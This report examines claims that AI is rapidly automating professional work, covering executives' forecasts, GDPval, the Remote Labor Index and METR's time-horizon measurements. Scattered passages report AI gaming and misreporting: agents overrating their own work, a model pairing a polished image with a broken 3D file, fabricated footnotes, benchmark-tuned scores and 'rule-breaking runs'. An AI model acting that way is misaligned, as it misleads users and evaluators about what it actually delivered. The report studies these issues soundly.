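# AI automation of knowledge work, and the claim that capabilities now arrive in months rather than years

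## What is being claimed, and what would make it true

Knowledge work is paid work that produces information or decisions, such as reports, programs, designs or diagnoses. Lawyers, accountants, engineers and analysts do it, mostly at a computer, and it is roughly what people mean by white-collar or high-level cognitive work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a few companies have sold large language models that can do parts of this work. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text until it can write text, including computer code, in response to requests. Many of the newer products are agents, which can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor and work through many steps without a person directing each one.

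By 2026, people in the AI industry and the press commonly claimed that AI was taking over high-level cognitive work and that abilities that once took years to appear now took months. People who repeat this claim often mean different things by it, and some versions could be true while others are false.

### The public statements

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the best-known version of this claim in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" in that period, and added that it was probably not displacing jobs yet. Later in the essay he used the word "disrupted", which is weaker because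 an employer can disrupt a job by changing its daily tasks without dismissing the person who does it. The five years from the interview end in May 2030, so the absence of mass unemployment in 2026 does not refute his forecast.

Amodei has an interest in the matter because Anthropic sells the technology. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company has confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the filing with US regulators that precedes a public sale of shares. Forecasting that the product can replace staff makes the product look better, but it also invites regulation and taxes. Amodei himself floated a levy of perhaps 3% on revenue from AI models in the Axios interview, so self-interest does not explain everything he says.

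Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set a much shorter deadline in a Financial Times interview that Fortune (2026) reported on 13 February. He expected AI to reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that most tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means between February and August 2027. Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI tool for office work, and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. As evidence that the shift had begun, Suleyman said that software developers already used "AI-assisted coding" for most of the code they produced, but this describes people working with a tool. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects instead that new and more demanding tasks will appear as AI takes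 over existing ones.

Two days before the Fortune report, Matt Shumer (2026) published *Something big is happening in AI*, a widely shared essay about his own working life. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he wrote. He told an AI what application he wanted, left his computer for four hours and came back to a finished product that needed no corrections. He argued that new techniques in 2025 had "unlocked a much faster pace of progress", and that models will almost certainly do near perfectly in six months what they only half manage today. He predicted that law, finance, medicine and other fields would follow software within one to five years. Shumer is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant, and he invests in the field. His account of his own work is first-hand, but his predictions for other fields are extrapolated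 from software, where a program can often check the result. Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied nine days later in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt*. They granted that AI completes complex, time-intensive tasks at record speed but called the essay's other conclusions irresponsible.

One of the most pointed sceptical statements comes from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who published a synthesis of 18 months of the company's internal research in July 2026. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts it with Amodei's warnings. McCrory wrote that he and his colleagues "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", and that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. He argues that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", strong on one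 task and weak on the next, so complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their errors. He too has an employer whose customers and regulators might welcome reassurance, but publicly disagreeing with his chief executive would be an odd way to provide it. McCrory also conceded that standard economic models allow for far more drastic effects if AI begins to automate innovation itself.

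Amodei and McCrory contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Amodei forecasts job losses that could come as late as 2030, while McCrory describes the middle of 2026 and looks one year ahead. Amodei's emphasis has also changed. Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 he described automation as multiplying what each worker can produce. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss.

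### Tasks and jobs, automation and assistance

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as a contract review. A job is a set of tasks and responsibility for how they fit together. Suleyman forecast that tasks would be automated, while Amodei forecast that jobs would be lost. McCrory looked at O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the tasks in each occupation, and found no occupation in which Claude handles all the tasks. Claude could still handle most of the tasks in many occupations.

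When a machine takes over most of a job, the number of people still needed depends on demand. Amodei argues from the history of farming that when machines do 90% of the work, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Suppose a market report takes an analyst 40 hours and a system takes over 36 of them. The analyst can now finish ten reports in the time of one. The firm still needs all its analysts if clients want ten times as many reports, but only 30% of them if clients want three times as many. If the analyst must also spend four hours checking the system's work, each report takes eight hours, output per analyst rises fivefold instead of tenfold, and the firm needs 60% of its analysts to meet the threefold demand.

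Amodei expects the worse outcome because he thinks the remaining 10% will not last. Developers collect the tasks on which a model fails and train the next model on them, and in his account most such weaknesses disappear within months. If he is right, people have little time to expand into the gaps. McCrory's word "stubbornly" implies that the same gaps will persist. The Irish Times column *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggests that forecasters may underrate what other people's jobs involve.

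Automation means the system delivers the finished result, while assistance, which many economists call augmentation, means a person does the work with the system's help. The same model can be used for both. When Shumer walks away for four hours and returns to a working application, he has automated a task. He also describes the managing partner of a law firm, who spends hours every day with AI and compares it to a team of associates. The partner is using it for assistance. Axios noted in May 2025 that Anthropic's research had found mainly assistance, and that Amodei expected use within companies to tip towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less".

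### Why professional work seemed safe

For most of the computer age, economists had a good reason to think that machines would not replace people in this kind of work. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane explained it in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). A conventional computer follows explicit rules, so it can replace people only in tasks for which a programmer can write the rules down, which they called routine tasks. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly are routine, but legal writing, medical diagnosis and managing people are not, because people who do them well cannot fully explain how. Computers gave these people cheaper calculation and information, which made them more productive and raised demand for them, while demand for clerks and machine operators fell.

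In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne still divided tasks into those computers could do and those they couldn't, but they moved some non-routine tasks into the first group. Machine learning, which derives its rules from examples, had made those tasks look feasible to automate. Frey and Osborne named three remaining obstacles: perceiving and manipulating objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence. With machine-learning specialists, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to score 702. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Risk was lower in occupations with higher wages and education, so the professions still looked comparatively safe.

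Ten years later, the pattern had reversed. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, three of them at OpenAI, estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) how far language models could affect each occupation in O*NET. They found that about 80% of US workers held jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% held jobs in which at least half were. Better-paid jobs and those that require a degree tended to be more exposed. The older theory had assumed that automating a task meant writing down its rules. A language model instead learns from examples of finished work, which the professions have produced in enormous quantity.

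A task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, judged this from written descriptions of the tasks, without testing any of them. Halving the time a task takes still leaves a person doing it, so exposure includes assistance. If exposed tasks fill 20 hours of a 40-hour week, the saving under this definition is at least ten hours, or a quarter of the week, though the job might be reported as half exposed. Exposure also doesn't measure whether any employer buys the software, what checking its output costs, or whether demand grows. High exposure is therefore a reason to look for effects in an occupation, but it doesn't forecast that people in that occupation will lose their jobs.

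### Three claims in one sentence

The popular claim combines three claims, about capability (AI can do professional work), speed (it is improving fast) and acceleration (the improvement is getting faster). Each can be true without the others. A system might do professional work well but have stopped improving, or improve very fast and still not do the work well.

Amodei's January essay contains both claims about pace. He first claims steady speed, describing "a smooth, unyielding increase" in cognitive capabilities. He then claims acceleration, arguing that this picture probably understates what is coming because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up the next generation of models. By September 2026 he had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the pace had increased drastically around that summer.

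"Months rather than years" can refer to a doubling time, the period in which some measured quantity doubles, or to an arrival time, the period in which AI goes from rarely succeeding at one kind of task to succeeding dependably. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. It gives a doubling time of about seven months, as a long-run average since 2019, for the length of task that a system completes half the time. But when AI overtakes human experts on a well-defined test, it has repeatedly taken one to two years to rise from well below their level to matching it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model 39%; models passed the experts within roughly a year. "Months" therefore fits the doubling time better than the arrival of a whole ability.

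Speed and acceleration are easy to confuse because exponential growth feels like acceleration. The table shows the longest task that each of two hypothetical systems can complete, at six-month intervals.

| Month | Steady system: task length | Hours gained | Doubling time | Accelerating system: task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – | 1 hour | – |
| 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 6 months | 2 hours | 6 months |
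| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 6 months | 8 hours | 3 months |
| 18 | 8 hours | 4 | 6 months | 64 hours | 2 months |

The steady system gains more hours in every period, so anyone who uses it will feel that progress is speeding up, even though its doubling time never changes. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress, so the term has meaning only when the scale is stated. Quantities such as task length are usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. Counted in doublings from one hour, 8 hours is at 3, and the steady system rises in a straight line by one unit every six months. The accelerating system's line curves upwards. The two systems are identical at month 6, and if the reading at month 12 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, nobody could tell them apart then either.

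Percentage scores need a different treatment because they cannot pass 100. A model that improves from 90% to 99% cuts its failures from one in ten to one in a hundred, but its 9-point gain looks like a slowdown compared with the 40-point gain from 50% to 90%. Log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, correct for this. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, so the two improvements are nearly equal.

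### What would count for and against

The three claims need different evidence, and failing one check does not mean failing all the others. Steady employment, for instance, would be evidence against forecasts of imminent job loss but little evidence about what the systems can do. The checks start with the systems themselves and end with the economy.

| Check | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
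|---|---|---|
| Whole pieces of professional work | Experts who do not know the maker accept the AI's finished work about as often as a professional's | High scores on exam questions, but clients would reject most finished work |
| Growth in achievable task length | A doubling time of months that holds for years, at high success rates as well as at 50% | A doubling time of years, or gains that vanish when the task demands reliability |
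| Arrival of one kind of task | Passage from rare to dependable success in under a year, and faster for newer tasks | A quick start, then a long stall short of dependable |
| Change in the pace | A shorter doubling time on several independent measures | A constant doubling time, or a bend that appears on only one measure or scale |
| Cause of a faster pace | A cause that can continue, such as AI that speeds up AI research | A one-off gain, or spending that cannot keep growing |
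| Perception and past forecasts | Dated forecasts that proved too slow | Dated forecasts that proved too fast, or a sense of speed that comes from frequent product releases |
| Real work compared with tests | Users get results near the test scores on their own work, with little repair | Work that passes the test fails a colleague's review |
| Firms' output | More or better finished products for the same labour | More activity, but no more finished products |
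| Employment | Jobs or hiring fall in exposed occupations relative to others, and interest rates or earlier over-hiring cannot explain it | No gap between exposed and other occupations, or a gap that opened before capable systems existed |

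## Test the systems on whole pieces of professional work

The most direct way to test whether AI can do professional work is to give an AI system and a professional the same assignment and have someone qualified compare the results. Exam questions are a poor substitute because clients need finished work, such as a usable contract. Since autumn 2025, two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) have made this comparison on a large scale: OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Models that do well on GDPval have failed most Remote Labor Index tasks, so it matters how each benchmark chooses its tasks and defines success.

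### Choosing the work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. They had a language model classify every task that O*NET lists for an occupation, and counted the occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done at a computer. They ended up with 44 occupations, whose combined pay is about $3 trillion a year.

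Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, modelled on work they had produced. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. The launch scores come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, five per occupation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, describes one task in which an account manager at a maker of medical equipment prepares a quote for a possible client. The system gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and deliver the quote as an Excel file.

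Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the freelance market instead. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking, and with some additions from other sources, they had 240 projects. Each includes the brief, the input files, the professional's finished product, and the hours and price the professional reported. The projects took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, but the medians are 11.5 hours and $200, so a minority of very large projects raises the averages.

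The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, describes one of these projects. A client wants an engagement ring redesigned to replace its rectangular emerald-cut stone with a marquise-cut one, which is pointed at both ends. The system receives a reference photo and a table of specifications. It must deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

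Both tests leave out large parts of professional work. GDPval has no tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversation with other people. The Remote Labor Index has no tutoring, project management or work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes anything its reviewers could not inspect in a web viewer, including back-end programming. Brand and Burnham consider this perhaps the most important selection rule, because it tilts the set towards video, 3D design and other multimedia work.

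### Judging the work

In GDPval, an expert from the task's occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the launch results, each model attempted each public task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Even without labels, some graders could probably guess which product came from a machine, because OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally gave its own name.

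Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the model, and the usual headline figure adds wins and ties. A model that is as good as the experts therefore scores 50% plus half the tie rate. If 20% of tasks end in ties, for example, it wins 40% and loses 40%, so it scores 60%.

The Remote Labor Index uses a standard that sounds stricter. Three reviewers compare the AI's product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would reject it, whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief equally well, or whether it is acceptable and also better overall. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the two passing grades. Its creators first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Reviewers know which product is the professional's, because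 it serves as the reference, so any prejudice against machine work could lower the scores. They spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, so they could miss a fault that takes an hour to find, which would raise the scores.

Mazeika and colleagues report that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, against 71% for the experts in GDPval. Agreement this high can occur by chance when nearly every project fails. Two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would still agree on about 95% of them. The designers also expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

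Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to replace them with a language model. When the Center for AI Safety tried this, its automated judge inflated the scores of new models. The Center had tuned the judge on four older models until its average pass rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of the work by GPT-5.5 and 18.8% of the work by Claude Opus 4.8, both newer models, while human reviewers passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One project shows how such an error can happen. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and delivered it alongside a crude and malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to see the flaws, and operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst.

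This is also why GDPval scores should not be mixed with those of GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA uses only the public tasks and has Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge the models against one another. It rates the models on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. The comparison includes no human work, so a high GDPval-AA rating shows that a model beats other models but cannot be converted into a success rate against professionals.

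### The rise on GDPval

When the test launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, with 47.6% wins or ties. It was still short of parity, since it lost more than half its comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 71%, which Brand and Burnham break down into 50% wins and 21% ties. With 21% ties, wins equal losses at a score of 60.5%, so GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the experts. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%, with more wins and fewer ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the latest official figures: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have been scored on other versions of the test, so their results do not continue this series.

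OpenAI designed the test, reports the scores and sells some of the models tested, which is a reason for caution. The launch results at least do not look like advertising, since a competitor's model ranked first.

The experts' preferences depended partly on presentation. Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where layout counts, while GPT-5 did better on plain text and made fewer errors of accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues found black squares in more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced. After they gave it a general instruction to turn its files into images and inspect them before delivery, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the rate at which experts preferred GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points. This gain is real because clients care whether a document is readable, but it came without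 any change in GPT-5's knowledge of the occupations and is different from an improvement in legal or financial judgement.

Developers can also tune their models to published tasks, deliberately or not. The company Mercor wrote more tasks in the same style and kept them private. Mercor's *OTS held-out GDPval leaderboard* gives scores for five models on both sets, and all five do worse on the private one, by 13 to 27 points. Grok 4.6 falls from 86.0% to 61.8% and Claude Fable 5 from 78.6% to 65.3%. Fable 5 ranks last of the five on the public tasks and first on the private ones. The private tasks may be harder, but extra difficulty that affected every model equally would not change the ranking. Some of the recent public scores are therefore probably too high, though Mercor's numbers are not enough to estimate reliably by how much.

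### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

Scores on the Remote Labor Index started near zero and have since risen steeply. The table lists the leading published results, plus Opus 4.8 because it ran under nearly the same conditions as Fable 5. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Published | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own agent product, up to $30 per project |
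| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Anthropic's Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | New setup, up to 24 hours and $50 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (first given as 16.1%) | 38 | New setup, up to 24 hours and $150 per project |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic's launch page gives no setup |

Fable 5's two scores differ because the first came from an incomplete evaluation. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported that score, 16.1%, on 6 July. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the missing ones. Both percentages fit 35 successes, the first out of 218 and the second out of 240. The later score of 15.8%, which is also on the leaderboard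 in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, fits 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 seems to have passed three of the remaining 22.

The 41.3% needs more care because it comes from the company that sells the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares it with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, dates the launch to 9 November. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, runs the benchmark's human evaluations and may well have run these, but Anthropic's launch page does not name the evaluator and refers readers to a separate document for its methods. All four percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (43, 50, 51 and 99), which suggests complete runs on the usual set. The match does not show who judged the work or what harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions)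 the models used.

The harness certainly changed before that. Brand and Burnham report that the designers' own harnesses at first gave models one hour in total and little of the relevant software. The designers improved both before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. For the July 2026 round, they switched to the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and allowed 24 hours and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. They also added a critic, a separate agent that inspects each product as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results because agents are too optimistic about their own work.

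The July results include no older model rerun under the new conditions, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from better models. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is cleaner because both had the new tools and the critic, and Fable 5 still passed almost twice as many projects. But Fable 5 had three times the budget per project, which the evaluators justified by its higher price per unit of text. These differences in setup matter a good deal to anyone using the series to measure the pace of AI progress, but they hardly matter to someone deciding whether to hire a freelancer, because a customer buys the model and the harness together.

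The small number of projects also limits these comparisons. Manus and Opus 4.6 differ by only four projects, and Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, 99 successes would give a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so chance alone could not explain the rise from roughly 20% to 41%.

The automation rate also gives small and large jobs equal weight. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects at launch, but those projects accounted for only $1,720, or 1.2%, of the $143,991 that professionals had charged for the full set.

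### Why GPT-5.5 could pass one test and fail the other

Under official human judging, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval and passed 6.25% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The July results count against project length as the reason, although the projects take a professional about four times as long on average and Brand and Burnham named length as one cause in February 2026. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had needed, the models' success rate did not fall as the hours rose. The models failed to transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours.

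Missing context does not explain the gap either. In both tests the system receives all the information it needs and little else, and nobody expects it to ask questions. This makes the tests easier than most office work, where finding out what the client wants is part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores on GDPval drop when the request contains less context.

The kind of product matters most. More than half of GDPval's tasks depend on research, and the result is typically text or an Office file. In one exception, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for a cable-winding system and delivers a 3D model with slides. Such products are the norm in the Remote Labor Index. Results also differed by type of product within that index. At launch, the few successes clustered in sound editing,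 image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues describe failures such as an 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, and some products had more than one of these problems.

The available tools made this worse. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop that the agents used, so the models had to use free alternatives. A freelancer forced to switch programs would also do worse. But GPT-5.5 did not score above 6.25% even with better tools and far more time, so a lack of tools and time can explain only part of the failure.

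The acceptance standard probably makes the Remote Labor Index somewhat harder than GDPval. On GDPval, a model's work only has to be preferred to one expert's version, so a mediocre answer can win if that version is mediocre. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a reasonable client would accept the work. Its reference products may be unusually good, too, since freelancers choosing which past job to sell have reason to pick one that went well. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes. One way to find out would be to have reviewers apply the client's standard to GDPval's products.

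The same score therefore means different things to employers with different mixes of work. If a system succeeds on 85% of documents and 6% of multimedia projects, a firm with 90 documents and 10 multimedia projects would get about 77 of its 100 assignments completed successfully. A design studio with the opposite mix would get about 14.

A modest success rate can still save time if someone can tell good work from bad. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed a workflow in which an expert tries the model first and does the task personally if the result is not good enough. Suppose that checking takes one hour and that the expert redoes every failure from scratch. With a success rate of 85%, a seven-hour task then takes the expert about two hours on average. A 28.9-hour freelance project takes 18 hours at the 41.3% success rate reported for Fable 5.2. At the 2.5% rate of October 2025, it takes slightly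 more than 29 hours, which is longer than doing it without the AI. These estimates hold only if the expert catches every failure. GDPval's graders could compare the model's work with a professional's version, which an employee usually doesn't have.

### Tests with messier material

Mercor's APEX-Agents is closer to office work in that the system must find the relevant files itself. Brand and Burnham describe 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, each of which would take a professional about two hours. In one task, the system must decide whether the data exposed in a particular breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The files it needs are mixed in with papers for another client and articles on other countries' privacy laws. A language model then checks the answer against a list of required facts.

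In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 30%, while the best official score on GDPval was 74%. The answers are mostly plain text and the tasks are short, so neither multimedia nor length can explain the low score. Clutter may be part of the reason, but Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder, which probably made them less typical of real work. The harness gave models 79 separate tools to manage, and Brand and Burnham suspect that a simpler coding agent would have done better.

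Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is broader, covering 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. The tasks are long professional workflows with verifiable outcomes, so the results depend less on a judge's taste. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score on the same tasks is 77.4%. If that score gives credit for partial success, as it appears to, many of the failed tasks were largely right, but an employer would still need someone to find the errors.

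### Whether a high score predicts economic effects

Patwardhan and colleagues wanted GDPval to give early notice of economic change. They argued that figures on adoption and growth are lagging indicators because they change only after companies have reorganised around a technology, which took years or decades for electricity and computers. Testing the models directly, they argued, would show their economic relevance "ahead of widespread adoption". OpenAI presented the benchmark as the next step in a progression from exam questions to freelance programming jobs to work from across the economy.

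Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval has fallen short in this role. GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts within months of GDPval's launch, yet by February 2026 the economic effects of AI remained muted. The essay's explanation is that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, so their designers choose clean tasks with a clear end, and success on those tasks does not carry over to messy work.

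The quiet economic statistics of early 2026 are weak evidence for this argument, because the essay appeared only about two months after the release of GPT-5.2, and the GDPval paper had cited delays of years. That is too soon to conclude that GDPval has failed as a leading indicator. The explanation also fits GDPval badly, because its official scores come from human experts who spend more than an hour on each comparison, not from an automatic grader. The essay is still right about what GDPval leaves out. The tasks are as clean as the essay complains, and the paper lists the fully specified, one-shot requests among the benchmark's limitations.

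The essay's own experiment supports the point better. Its author gave AI agents three pieces of work that Epoch's staff had already done. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of an economic model, and the site worked, but many of its predictions differed vastly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article and revised it after about forty comments, but the author would still have preferred to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text of an article into the newsletter platform Substack but made up the footnotes. The author deliberately picked hard tasks, and much stronger models have appeared since. But copying an article into Substack and onto Epoch's website takes a person about two hours and needs no professional judgement, so that failure is hard to reconcile with an expert-level score.

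Brand and Burnham, writing for the same institute a week later, drew a narrower conclusion. They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, mainly for isolated tasks that a person hands over, while planning and checking take up more of that person's day. The essay proposes a test that anyone can run on their own work, which is to pick a few recurring assignments, have each new model attempt them from the original materials, and record whether the result was good enough to use. Its author spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of the three assignments.

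## Measure how fast the achievable task length grows

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval show that AI systems have improved, but they are poorly suited to measuring how fast, because their scores cannot pass 100% and any fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person needs for them. METR calls this length the time horizon, and its scale has no maximum. Many claims that AI abilities double every few months are based on METR's chart of time horizons.

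### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands for the computer). One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics processor so that an existing program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. Software scores every result.

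METR then paid skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. Their 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the length is four hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Next, each model attempts each task several times in a harness. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task, and METR now runs six. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is a level that skilled people reached.

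Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to this decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. The whole quantity inside σ is the log-odds of success, so the formula assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by the same amount.

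For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for the model as a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. The log-odds of 80% are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386, and ln(289 / 27) = 2.371, so β = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585. The formula then gives σ(0.585 × ln(289 / 60)) = σ(0.92), or about 71%, for a one-hour task and 43% for an eight-hour task. The same curve would put the 95% horizon at just under two minutes, though Kwa and colleagues warn that their data cannot support confident estimates at such high success rates.

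The 80% horizon can grow at a different rate from the 50% horizon. A comment in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Opus 4.5 finished long tasks more often but was hardly more dependable on short ones. Over the longer run, Kwa and colleagues found that the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%. The 80% horizons they measured were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter.

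The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for successive frontier models (the most capable at the time) and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### The series and its doubling times

The table shows how METR's estimates have grown since GPT-4. The values for GPT-4 and the 2025 models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced an expanded suite of 228 tasks (TH1.1). The values for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

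| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
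| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (METR's estimate) | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (METR's estimate) | 11 to over 270 hours | depends on how METR counts rule-breaking runs |

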